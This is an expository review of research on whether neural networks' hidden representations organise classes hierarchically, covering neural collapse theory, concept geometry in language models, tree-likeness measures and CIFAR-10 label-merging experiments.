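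The program sorts the vectors by length and divides the range of lengths into overlapping intervals. It then clusters the vectors within each interval, draws each cluster as a node, and links any two nodes that share a vector. In the last convolutional layer, short vectors from many classes formed a mixed centre, and longer vectors formed branches that mostly contained a single class. The classes were less separated in earlier layers.

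Purvine and colleagues mainly report that individual classes separate, although they describe the graphs as showing how the network organizes hierarchical class knowledge. Ten single-class branches around one centre form only a star, whereas a hierarchy would need shared branches, such as one for animals that later divides into cat, dog and the other animals.

The mixed centre may also result from sorting the vectors by length. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, whatever their classes, while two vectors of length 10 can be up to 20 apart. If each class has its own direction, short vectors from different classes lie close together and long ones lie far apart. The graph can then have a centre and branches even if no particular classes are similar.

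Purvine and colleagues judged the graphs mostly by eye, but they also measured the *purity* of each node, which is 1 divided by the number of classes in it. Purity rose with depth, which is evidence that the classes separate. The measure ignores proportions, so a node with 999 horses and one deer scores 0.5, the same as a node with 500 of each. A node of cats and dogs also scores the same as a node of cats and trucks, so purity cannot detect superclasses.

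The mapper graphs kept their branches when the researchers added a little noise to the images. Similar branches appeared in four networks trained on ImageNet. The evidence that the structure doesn't depend on the training run is less direct. Purvine and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18 networks from different starting weights and used another method to compare the overall shapes of their layers. The pattern of differences between layers was very similar across networks, with correlations of about 0.91. But they didn't compare the networks' mapper graphs, so this result doesn't show that the same classes would branch together each time.

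### Families of features in language models

Language models have no short list of classes like CIFAR-10's, so researchers often study the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from their activations. Each direction, called a *feature*, ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. In an informal experiment, researchers applied HDBSCAN to features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B to see whether the features formed a hierarchy from general to specific concepts.

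HDBSCAN left most features out of any cluster. It labelled more than 90% of them as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 Small, it assigned at most about 35% to clusters, and reached that share in only one layer. This may mean that most features are not closely related to others, but the percentages also depend on HDBSCAN's settings. Features labelled as noise can still be meaningful.

Some of the clusters were easy to interpret. One contained features for compass directions such as "northern" and "southern", another combined different uses of the word "side", and a third covered the days of the week. These clusters group related features, but they don't show that the groups form a hierarchy. In a PCA plot, the features for the days followed a nonlinear pattern similar to one found in earlier work. If the days form a circle, as their weekly order suggests, no tree can represent all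 the distances between them, because each day is close to both of its neighbours.

The researchers suggested that one cluster might correspond to a single, more general feature in a smaller autoencoder. That feature would be one level above the cluster in a hierarchy, but they didn't report any measurements that tested this. The clustering used the angles between learned directions, not the model's activations on particular texts, so it doesn't show which features the model uses together.

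### Concepts as nested directions

Park and colleagues proposed a more exact geometry for hierarchical concepts in language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains it with the concepts animal, bird and fish. If moving an activation vector in one direction makes the model more likely to choose words for animals, moving it in a second direction should change which animal the model writes about, for example from a bird to a fish, without changing the overall likelihood of animal words. The bird concept is then the animal direction plus a refinement at a right angle to it.

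Park and colleagues tested this geometry on the model's *unembedding vectors*, the weights it uses to choose its next token, rather than on hidden activations. These vectors are the rows of W in logits = Wh + b, with one row for each token in the vocabulary instead of one for each image class. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also requires each concept to be a single token, so it cannot represent Babe Ruth, for example, as a member of the class of baseball players. That paper therefore studies intermediate layers and multi-token names.

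Right angles are weak evidence for such a hierarchy, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors have 2,048 entries, and two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

Even the right angle between a broad concept and its refinement can arise without any meaning. Take a list A of a words and a shorter list B of b words, all of which are also in A. Give every word an independent random vector with squared length v, and let m_A and m_B be the averages for the two lists. If the word vectors are almost perpendicular, then

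m_A · m_A ≈ a · v/a² = v/a

m_A · m_B ≈ b · v/(ab) = v/a

m_A · (m_B − m_A) ≈ 0

The first line sums over *a* words, which each contribute *v*/*a*². In the second, only the *b* shared words contribute, with *v*/(*ab*) each. The broad average is perpendicular to the refinement because B lies inside A. The result would be the same if we called 100 random words "animals" and 20 of them "birds".

This objection applies whenever researchers estimate a concept's direction from the average of its words. They can answer it by testing words left out of the average. If "bird" is a real category, a left-out bird name should point partly in the bird direction, whereas a new random vector would be almost perpendicular to it. Researchers can also fill the nested lists with random words while keeping each list the same size. If the angles stay the same, they are not evidence of a hierarchy of meanings.

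Nava and Wyart make a prediction that random vectors would not satisfy. They begin with the observation that words close to each other in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. They measure the distance d between two words by the number of steps between them in the tree, and find that the average strength of co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with d. For a small tree of organisms, they use the formula

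f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

The words are organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. According to the theory, the dot product of two word vectors at distance d is f(d). The resulting 7 × 7 table has seven independent patterns. Each has a strength, or *eigenvalue*, that measures how much of the vectors' total squared length the pattern accounts for. The eigenvalues are about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8, 1.8, 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1.

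The first pattern depends only on a word's level in the tree, and the second separates plants from animals. The two patterns with strength 1.8 separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Broad divisions therefore account for more of the geometry than fine ones. Seven random vectors of equal length would give seven nearly equal strengths, and the patterns would have no consistent relation to the tree.

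Nava and Wyart prove that the main divisions appear in this order for any regular binary tree if co-occurrence is positive and decreases with distance. They report the predicted order in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. This order is better evidence of a hierarchy than right angles alone.

The two patterns also show how easily someone reading a plot can confuse nested and crossed structure. Because the patterns are equally strong, any mixture of them fits just as well. One mixture puts flower and bird on one side and tree and fish on the other, as if each pair shared an attribute. If flower and bird did share an attribute that tree and fish lacked, this mixture would be stronger than the one that pairs flower with fish. Researchers should therefore compare the strengths as well as the plots.

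Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry can arise from the statistics of word pairs, without a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Chater and Conkey had found something similar for Elman's network.

### Tree-likeness in prompt tokens

Another way to look for hierarchy is to test whether distances between activation vectors fit a tree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied the four-point test to ten language models with public weights. For each prompt and layer, they took the activation vectors of all the prompt's tokens, sampled 2,000 sets of four, and divided delta by the largest distance. Lower values mean a better fit to a tree. They made 818,904 measurements on prompts about mathematics, programming, common sense and factual truth.

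In the unspecialized Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the median for all four kinds of prompt was 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers and fell to between 0.549 and 0.676 in the final layer. Across the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final-layer medians for the four kinds of prompt ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. Yang and colleagues conclude that middle layers are far from tree-like and that final layers are usually more tree-like.

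These numbers do not match the paper's formula. With delta defined as usual, the ratio cannot exceed 0.5 in general, or about 0.293 for the straight-line distances that Yang and colleagues used. Even the lowest of these final-layer medians is above 0.293. If the program left out the factor of one half in delta, the limit would be about 0.586, but the values in the middle layers are well above that too.

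The ratio could exceed the limit if the program missed the largest distance, for instance by looking for it among different pairs of tokens. The error could also be in the published formula. If all the values are too high by the same factor, comparisons between layers remain valid, but another kind of error could change even the order of the layers. The values can't show how tree-like any layer is until someone recalculates them.

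Some differences between models persisted when the researchers changed the distance measure. On 50 programming prompts, the final-layer median was 0.665 for the unspecialized Qwen2.5 model and 0.422 for a version trained further on code, and the code-trained version scored lower on every prompt. For the code that the two models generated, the difference had the same direction under three other distance measures. Training on code may therefore have changed the geometry, but this comparison relies on the same unexplained scale.

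Even correct values would not show whether classes form a hierarchy, because the points in this study are tokens in one prompt, not average representations of categories over many inputs. Equally spaced points also have a delta of 0, so a final layer that spread a prompt's tokens out more evenly could lower delta even if the tokens formed no hierarchy.

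## Why training theory predicts equally spaced classes

Image classifiers usually learn from labels that contain no information about which classes are alike. The target for a cat image is a *one-hot label*, a list with a 1 for cat and a 0 for every other class, so dog and truck are equally wrong answers. Any hierarchy among the class means must therefore come from the images or from the way the network learns, and training may remove it.

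Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually the *cross-entropy*. For an image of class c it is

loss = −log( exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) )

where z_j is the logit for class j and the sum runs over all classes. Exchanging the logits of two wrong classes leaves the loss unchanged. With three classes, a cat image that gets a logit of 4 for cat and 0 for both dog and truck has a loss of 0.036. If the dog logit rises to 1 and the truck logit falls to −1, the loss rises to 0.055, and the opposite change has the same effect. For a given total of the wrong logits, the loss is lowest when they are all equal.

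### Neural collapse and its measures

Papyan and colleagues continued training long after their networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They gave the name *neural collapse* to the state that the last hidden layer approached. It has four properties, each with a measure that falls towards zero:

| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| The images of a class shrink to their class mean | Variance within classes relative to variance between class means |
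| The class means have equal lengths and equal angles, seen from their common centre | Relative variation in length, and standard deviation of the cosines between pairs |
| Each class's row of W points in the same direction as its class mean | Distance between the table of weights and the table of means, after scaling both to the same size |
| The network picks the class with the nearest mean | Share of test images for which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

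The experiments covered seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). For each combination of collection and family, Papyan and colleagues tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest test error, training 480 networks in all. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other collections. The measures kept falling after training accuracy had reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet).

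The first measure covers only the directions in which the class means differ. For each of these directions, it divides the variance within classes by the variance between the means, then adds up these ratios and divides by the number of classes. It can therefore reach zero while the images of a class still vary in other directions, in ways that affect a UMAP plot or a dendrogram.

### The distance between collapsed classes

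The second property fixes all the distances between classes. Let m_1 to m_K be the class means measured from their common centre, so that they add up to zero. If each has length r and every pair has the same cosine q, the squared length of their sum is

0 = K·r² + K(K − 1)·r²·q

and therefore q = −1/(K − 1). The squared distance between any two means is

r² + r² − 2r²q = 2r²·K/(K − 1)

The distance between any two class means is thus r·√(2K/(K − 1)), or about 1.49r for ten classes. The cat mean is exactly as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean. In a dendrogram of such means, every join is at height 1.49r, so any grouping it shows is arbitrary.

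Real networks only approach this state. If the cosines still range from −0.16 to −0.06, the distances range from 1.46r to 1.52r. The measures show that such differences shrink during training, but not whether the remaining differences are random. A nearly flat tree could therefore still be the same in every training run.

### The proofs and what they leave out

Most proofs of neural collapse rely on a drastic simplification. A large network can give each training image almost any activation vector, so the theory drops all the layers that compute these vectors and treats the vectors themselves as free variables. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimize

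average loss + (λ_W/2)·‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)·‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)·‖b‖²

where H holds the free activation vectors and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The three added terms are a form of *weight decay*, a penalty on large numbers. Without a penalty or limit there would be no best solution, because once every image is on the right side of the boundaries, doubling all the logits always reduces the loss further.

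If all classes have equally many images and the layer has at least K units, every solution with the lowest possible loss is a simplex arrangement, in which all images of a class share one vector. With more than K units, gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches such a solution, because every other point with zero slope has a direction that leads downhill. Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with three optimization methods, and all three produced neural collapse. This suggests that the collapse comes more from the loss and the network's flexibility than from the optimization method.

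*On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) derives the equal spacing from the symmetry of the loss. Cross-entropy is convex, so the loss at an average of several outputs is never higher than the average of their losses. Replacing the logits of all cat images with their average therefore cannot increase the loss, and each class can shrink to a point. If the logit vector can be no longer than R, the best vector for cat gives every wrong class the same logit, because the wrong classes all play the same role in the loss. With ten classes and R = 1, the logit is 0.949 for cat and −0.105 for each other class. The best vector for any other class has the same numbers in a different order, so any two of these vectors are 1.49 apart. A similar argument applies to the last hidden layer.

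This argument doesn't depend on what the images show. Zhu and colleagues found collapse even in networks trained on random labels, where "cat" is an arbitrary set of pictures. Equal spacing is therefore no evidence that a network has learned its classes as separate concepts.

The lack of inputs is also the model's main weakness. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) says that free vectors, which exist only for training images, have "no hope of generalizing to a test set". In a real network, the same weights process every image, so the vectors of similar images can't move independently. E and Wojtowytsch give an example with three points on a line, the outer two in one class and the middle one in another. A network with one hidden layer can't set its outputs for the three points independently, so the argument for collapse fails. They conclude that we can't expect full collapse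 unless the layer before the last hidden one has already arranged the images conveniently.

*Neural Collapse*, a review of this work by Kothapalli (2022), describes an alternative to the free-features model called *local elasticity*. Local elasticity models how the classes gradually separate, using stochastic differential equations and a measure of similarity between examples, so the result depends on the data. The free-features model has been more popular.

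### When the conditions fail

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse: classes of equal size, labels without noise, no more classes than the layer's width plus one, and training that continues long after the network stops making errors on the training data. When one of these conditions isn't met, class means can form groups, though not necessarily meaningful ones.

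Wu and Papyan cite work on unequal class sizes in a model closely related to the free-features model. Half the classes have many images and half have few. Beyond a certain imbalance, the small classes all end up with the same weights, an effect known as *minority collapse*. A dendrogram of those weights would put all the small classes in one branch, even if they were as different as orchids and fire engines.

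Changing the labels matters only if it breaks the symmetry between wrong classes. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) proves that the simplex arrangement remains the only best solution for a family of losses. The family includes label smoothing, which moves a little of the target from the right class to all classes equally, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. A soft label of 0.9 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck breaks the symmetry. Without weight decay, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the truck logit by log 4, or about 1.39, so the cat vector has to lean towards dog. Wu and Papyan cite a finding that memorizing noisy labels probably weakens the collapse.

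Classes cannot be equally spaced when there are too many for the layer's width. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the class means then spread out to make the largest cosine between any two as small as possible. With two units and four classes, the means form the corners of a square. If each mean is a distance r from the centre, neighbours are 1.41r apart and opposite corners are 2r apart. Colour and shape produce the same pattern in a crossed structure, but here the four classes need not share any attributes.

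The training loss doesn't determine which classes become neighbours in the square, but Gao and colleagues found that networks with the same arrangement and the classes in different positions differed greatly on new images. The images probably influence which classes become neighbours. Cat and dog were neighbours in all ten of the networks with two-dimensional representations mentioned at the start, which would be very unlikely if all positions were equally probable.

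Weight decay can also favour *low-rank solutions*, in which the class means differ in only a few directions. The free-features model has a single table of weights after the free vectors. Consider instead a chain of L tables, counting the free vectors as the first, with nothing but multiplication between them. The smallest total of squared entries that can produce a given table of logits is

L · Σ s_i^(2/L)

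where the *singular values* s_i measure the strength of the independent patterns in the table. To give each of ten classes a lead of at least 1 over all others, equal spacing needs nine patterns of strength 1, and the sum is 9 for any L. Ten means on a circle need only two patterns, but each must have a strength of about 26, because neighbouring classes are so close together. The sum for the circle is 52 for two tables, 10.2 for four and 7.4 for five. From five tables on, the circle is cheaper than equal spacing. Practical networks have nonlinear steps, so they needn't follow this calculation, but it shows that the prediction of equal spacing depends on modelling only the last layer.

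Wu and Papyan cite a study of small ResNets in which the spread within classes levelled off before the other measures did. If training stops early, a network can therefore have compact classes, and separate clusters in a UMAP plot, while its class means are still unequally spaced.

Finally, Papyan and colleagues computed their class means from training images and used test images only for the fourth measure. Their ResNet for CIFAR-10 misclassified about one test image in nine, and such errors can change a tree built from test images. Suppose the training means are equally spaced, but 8% of the cat test images land exactly on the dog mean and 8% of the dog test images land exactly on the cat mean. The test means of cat and dog are then 1.25r apart, while each is 1.43r from truck. A tree built from the test images would join cat and dog first, but that branch would only repeat what a table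 of the network's errors already shows.

### Targets with shared attributes

Zhu and colleagues point out that the free-features model is equivalent to a linear network (one whose units only multiply and add) with two layers of weights, in which each training image enters as its own one-hot list. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed nearly the same network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, with squared error as the loss and no weight decay. But their targets were lists of features, so given the item "canary", the network had to output that a canary can move and fly.

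Write the targets as a table with a column for each item and a row for each feature. A *singular value decomposition* splits this table into independent patterns, each of which links a contrast between items to the features that go with it. Under gradual training from small weights, a pattern with singular value s grows in the network as

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is its tiny initial strength and τ sets the overall speed. The pattern stays close to zero for a while, then rises quickly to s. The waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong patterns appear first. In a network with a single layer of weights, all patterns appear at nearly the same time, so the stages require depth.

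One of the paper's simulations uses four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. One feature applies to all four, one to the animals, one to the plants, and each item also has a feature of its own. The next table compares this case with one-hot labels and with coloured shapes whose features are red, blue, circle and square. It leaves out a common scale factor and assumes a₀ = 0.001.

| Targets | Singular values | Time until half learned, in units of τ |
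|---|---|---|
| Nested features | 2.65, 1.73, 1, 1 | 1.5, 2.2, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Crossed attributes | 2, 1.41, 1.41 | 1.9, 2.6, 2.6 |
| One-hot labels | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 for all four |

With nested features, the network first learns what all items have in common, then the difference between animals and plants, and then the individual items. Equal one-hot targets on unrelated inputs give four equal singular values, so the network learns no distinction before another.

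The hidden representation goes through the same stages, because the strength of each pattern also determines how far apart it places the items. The separation ratio for canary and salmon (the distance between them divided by the smaller distance to a plant) is 0.46 at time 2.7τ and 0.86 at the end of training. The hierarchy is clearest midway through training and weaker, though still present, at the end. With one-hot labels, the ratio is 1 throughout.

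However, an early broad split does not prove that the classes form a hierarchy. In the crossed case, colour and shape have equal strength, and the network learns them together. If more features depended on colour, the network would learn colour first, but shape would still cut across it. Saxe and colleagues discuss a real-world example, the attributes male and female, which link animals and plants that are far apart in any family tree. They also show that a network can learn fine distinctions before broad ones if members of the same group have opposite features.

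The task also does not fully determine the hidden distances. Two of the linear networks that started from small random weights ended with nearly identical similarity matrices. Two that started from large random weights learned the same outputs, but their similarity matrices differed. A tree built from hidden activations can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function.

### Where the images come in

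Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are unrelated, but photographs of cats and dogs share fur, eyes and backgrounds. The same equations can cover this case if the seven features describe the inputs and the targets are one-hot labels. The network again learns to separate animals from plants before it separates individual items, and the separation ratio again ends at 0.86. Similarities between images can therefore cause a linear network to learn in stages and keep a lasting hierarchy, even though the labels are all equally far apart.

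This could explain why Alsallakh and colleagues saw broad groups appear in AlexNet's confusion matrix before narrow ones. AlexNet's class labels had no hierarchy, but the images had similarities. Networks with many nonlinear layers can rearrange the images more than the linear network can, so the classes can be equally spaced by the last hidden layer.

Language models also differ from image classifiers in what they are trained to predict. In next-token prediction, every token in the vocabulary is a class, and Wu and Papyan note that all four of their conditions fail. They trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens, using layers of 64 to 1,024 units and at most ten epochs. Each token had 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. More than half of the text sequences began with "Once upon a time",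 but a comma followed in only about three quarters of these, so no model could predict every token correctly.

In larger models and with longer training, the class means spread more evenly over a sphere, although they couldn't become equidistant. This is an overall tendency across tokens, so related words can still stay closer together. Many contexts allow either "cat" or "dog" as the next word, so the targets resemble soft labels with shared features. This is consistent with the link Nava and Wyart found between co-occurrence and hierarchical geometry.

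### Why a hierarchy may be missing

If the class means in a last hidden layer form no hierarchy, the theory suggests three possible causes, and each would leave different traces.

The loss is one possible explanation for the equal spacing. If training on one-hot labels has pushed the classes apart, copies of the network saved earlier in training should show clearer groups of classes, and separation ratios should rise towards 1 as training continues. Delta, from the four-point test, should be close to zero at the end of training. Retraining with hierarchical labels should bring the groups back.

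Delta stays large when the similarities between classes cross. In that case, the classes may never have had a nested structure, so longer training isn't needed to explain the missing tree. A researcher should first check that the layer is wide enough, because too many classes in too few dimensions can produce the same result.

The last hidden layer may also be too late to look for groups, in which case an earlier layer of the same network should still contain them. Going back one layer may not be enough, because if E and Wojtowytsch are right, the collapse happens only if the layer before the last hidden one has already arranged the classes favorably.

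## Training experiments in which hierarchy appears, fades or persists

In ordinary training, the images and the labels both shape the hidden representation, and the finished network doesn't show which of them produced a given group of classes. Researchers can separate the two influences by changing the labels and keeping the images, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu did with CIFAR-10 in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023).

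### Ten classes under five labels

One experiment merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The pairs follow the dataset's class numbering, so they are arbitrary. A ResNet-18 then learned the five merged labels, which did not distinguish dogs from airplanes.

If neural collapse were complete, dogs and airplanes, which shared a training label, would end up at the same point in the last hidden layer. To test this, Yang and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between images for each pair of original classes, including each class paired with itself. The airplane–dog distance would be as small as the airplane–airplane distance if only the labels mattered, and as large as the distance between airplane and any other class if only the images mattered.

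Early in training, the images drew together into ten groups, one for each original class. Later, the classes that shared a label moved closer together. Long after the network stopped making errors on its training images, airplanes and dogs were close to each other, but airplanes were still closer to other airplanes. By the standard measures, the five labels had collapsed and their means were approaching equal spacing.

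t-SNE plots of one merged label at a time showed two separate clusters, which matched the original classes. The clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, so a second test is more convincing. Yang and colleagues used t-SNE and k-means to divide the training images of each merged label into two clusters. They then used the ten clusters as new labels and trained a linear probe to predict them from the activation vectors. On the original test set, the probe identified the correct original class more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If each merged label had been split at random, the probe would have been correct at most about 50% of the time.

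The procedure used some outside knowledge, because the researchers knew that each label contained two classes and matched clusters to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. With thousands of images per class, this matching adds almost nothing to the accuracy of a random split, so the original classes were readable from the representation. Testing whether they affected the network's answers would require interventions.

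A dendrogram of this network's ten class means would show a real hierarchy in which airplane joins dog at the lowest level. Even if the tree passed every test of fit, its branches would not show which objects look alike. The labels produce the upper level, and the images produce the finer level, which separates dogs from airplanes.

### How collapsed classes can stay separate

Collapse is compatible with the recovery of ten classes, as an invented example shows. Suppose the five label means are all 10 apart. Within one label, the airplane and dog means are 0.2 apart, and the images scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.02 along the line joining them. The variance within labels along this line is then less than 0.03% of the variance between labels, so the label looks like a single point in any plot of the whole data set. But the two class means are ten standard deviations apart,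 and a linear probe separates them easily because it can give a small difference a large weight.

When a measure of neural collapse is low, the remaining variation is therefore small compared with the distances between labels, but it isn't necessarily noise.

Yang and colleagues also prove that separate classes can form under one label in a much simpler network with one hidden layer. Its inputs come from four round clouds of points whose centres lie at right angles to one another, and each of the two labels covers two clouds. After a certain number of training steps, points from the same cloud have much more similar activation vectors than points from different clouds with the same label.

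The conditions are restrictive. For example, they can be met with million-dimensional inputs, about 80 training examples and about 14 hidden units. The proof also covers only a limited early period of training, while the network's units respond weakly. It can help explain why the ten groups appear, but not why they survive 1,000 epochs.

### Twenty labels for ten classes

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class into two, giving twenty labels. No visible feature distinguishes the two halves of the cat class, for example, so the network could learn to tell them apart only by memorizing individual images.

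Early in training, the two halves of each class moved together, and the network again formed ten groups. The halves separated later, but at the end of training they were still closer to each other than to other classes. The theory of free activation vectors predicts equal distances between all twenty labels. These networks instead nested the labels in ten pairs, and this time the upper level came from the images and the lower level from the labels.

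### Exceptions and similar classes

Yang and colleagues found the extra structure in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but not in a VGG network. In the VGG network, merged classes such as airplane and dog moved together from the start, until examples from different classes were as close to each other as examples from the same class. The researchers could not explain this exception. The strength of the structure also varied with the training settings in the ResNet runs, which covered nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

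Similar classes are harder to separate. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, has 100 classes officially divided into 20 groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained only on the group labels separated some classes within the groups but mixed others. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were distinct from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When the researchers formed the 20 groups at random, the classes within each group were much better separated, which agrees with what *Probing clustering in neural network representations* found for subclasses of ImageNet.

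One experiment varied similarity directly by training small networks on artificial clouds of points, with each pair of clouds sharing a label. The average squared distance between points in partner clouds was divided by the average squared distance between points in the same cloud. A ratio near 1 means the network does not distinguish the partners. The ratio rose when the partners were further apart in the input, when the input had more dimensions and when the hidden layer was wider. Weight decay made no difference in this setting.

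In these experiments, the lower level of the hierarchy is clearest when the classes under one label have little in common and faintest when they form a sensible group, which makes natural hierarchies harder to find.

### Similarity that fades during training

The merged-label networks keep differences within a label, but similarities between labels can behave differently. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tracked these similarities through training in three artificial languages. They wanted to know how language models learn that words are related when most long passages occur only once in the training text. Each such passage has a single next word, so its target is a one-hot label.

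In the first language, every input has three parts: a unique number, a colour word and a shape word. The colour word names a variety of red or blue, such as dark red, and the shape word names a variety of circle, square, triangle or star. The network must predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Each label has 100 of the 800 inputs, and the labels don't encode any similarity between, for example, a red circle and a red square.

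Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on these inputs and recorded the dot product of every pair of last-layer activation vectors in a similarity matrix. They compared this matrix with two reference matrices. The semantic reference counts the attributes that two inputs share, giving two for the same label, one for the same colour or shape only, and zero otherwise. The equal-spacing reference treats all inputs with different labels as equally dissimilar.

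The correlation with the semantic reference rose early, to nearly 1 in some models, and then fell, while the correlation with the equal-spacing reference kept rising. In the examples shown, the network's matrix resembled the semantic reference at epoch 30 and had moved towards equal spacing by epoch 10,000.

The two references resemble each other because both give their highest value to pairs with the same label. For the eight colour-and-shape labels, they correlate at about 0.71, so a perfectly collapsed network would still score about 0.71 on the semantic scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the same-label pairs. The semantic correlation again rose early and declined later, so this pattern did not merely reflect the collapse of each label.

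The widest models came closest to the semantic reference early in training and closest to equal spacing at the end. This counts against the idea that networks group related labels only because they have too few dimensions to separate them. But the models of width 4 and 6 could not have reached equal spacing, because eight equally spaced points need seven dimensions.

The movement towards equal spacing was also uneven across layers, and was generally strongest near the output. In the first language, labels with a shared attribute could still be closer together in earlier and middle layers after this grouping had largely disappeared from the last layer.

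### Two crossed languages and one nested one

Colour and shape cross in the first language, so its early structure is not a hierarchy. If the network matched the semantic reference exactly, the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square would form the corners of a square, which has the highest delta that straight-line distances allow. If the labels were all equally far apart, delta would be zero. Delta would therefore fall as the meaningful structure was lost, and the labels would not form nested groups at either extreme.

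The second language is also crossed. Its sentences follow a fixed template, and the network must predict the object's class from the classes of the subject and verb together. Ten subject classes and ten verb classes give 100 combinations. Some verb classes are much more common than others, as in real vocabularies, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the equal-spacing reference with a version for unequal label frequencies. The semantic structure again peaked early and weakened later, and it rose and fell more in wider models. Some similarity between different labels remained at the end, which they attribute to the unequal frequencies.

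Only the third language nests labels inside categories. Its sentences have a tree structure, marked with brackets, and each word belongs to one category. The final word must come from the same category as an earlier word, and the tree determines which earlier word. The semantic reference gives a similarity of 1 to pairs of inputs whose final words share a category and 0 to all other pairs. This language has 2,000 inputs and 16 labels.

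Here the semantic peak came later, and the categories were still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs. Narrow models, with widths of 8 and 16, kept more of the category structure than wide ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree is harder to learn and that the network may tend to learn a simpler arrangement by category, especially when it is narrow.

The language's design suggests another explanation. The earlier words determine the category of the final word but not which word of that category appears, so the network has to memorize the input to get the exact label right, just as the ResNet had to memorize which cats belonged to which random half. In both experiments, the broad groups, which the inputs predict, remain visible longest. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

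### Why shared attributes appear first

To explain the early stage, Zhao and colleagues analysed a *spherical bag-of-words model*, which has no attention and ignores word order. For the colours and shapes, the model learns one vector for each unique number, colour and shape. It adds an input's three vectors and scales the sum to length 1. A final linear step computes the logits.

A red circle and a red square use the same vector for "red". When training on a red circle changes that vector, it also moves the red square. Suppose the final weights W are fixed in a simplex arrangement and each label has m examples. The first theorem states that one training step changes the examples of the eight labels approximately in proportion to

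W(I + m·S)

where I is the identity matrix and S is the table of shared attributes between labels. With five examples per label, a red circle moves 11 parts towards its own label's direction, five parts towards each of the four labels that share its colour or shape, and not at all towards the other three. The theorem assumes that the network starts with nearly equal probabilities for all labels, activation vectors of similar length, and little agreement between any vector and its correct label.

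The formula also shows how a crossed structure can briefly look like a tree. Each colour covers four labels and each shape covers two, so the first step strengthens the contrast between colours about twice as much as the contrasts between shapes. The middle column of the next table gives the values that result if growth continues in these proportions until the random starting positions no longer matter. All distances are relative to the largest, and the separation ratio compares the distances among the four red labels with their distance to the nearest blue one.

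| | Semantic reference | First-step proportions | Equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Same shape, different colour | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Nothing in common | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delta | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Separation ratio, red labels | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |

In the middle column, as in the earlier mixed case of birds and airplanes, a dendrogram would correctly put the stronger contrast at the top, and only delta would show the similarity in shape.

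According to the second theorem, the scaled vectors end up exactly equally spaced if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Each input has its own number, so the network can adjust that number's vector until shared colours and shapes no longer matter. Without the scaling to length 1, according to Zhao and colleagues, the model keeps its semantic structure even at convergence. They assume rather than prove that training reaches the lowest loss, but in their simulations the vectors did move from the semantic arrangement towards equal spacing.

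### Reconciling the two results

Zhao and colleagues present their early stage as an answer to questions that the CIFAR-10 experiments left open. It explains why similarities in the input shaped the representation before the labels did in both studies, but not why classes merged under one label stayed separate for 1,000 epochs.

The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different distances. The merged-label networks also moved towards equal spacing between their five labels, but a small difference survived within each label. Such differences could also exist in the artificial-language experiment, where the label "red circle" covers nine combinations of colour and shape words, such as dark red with small circle. Small remaining differences between these combinations would hardly change a correlation computed over all pairs of inputs.

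The twenty-label experiment is harder to reconcile, because the distances between its labels stayed unequal. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the contrast. In the first language, the weights were updated once per epoch, for a total of 10,000 updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 epochs would involve more than 10,000 updates unless each update used at least 5,000 images. The ease of memorizing may matter more. Every input in the artificial language carries a unique number that the network can use to identify it, while two photographs of cats share most of what the network can detect. The effect of that similarity can therefore be hard to remove by training, even in a network large enough to fit every label.

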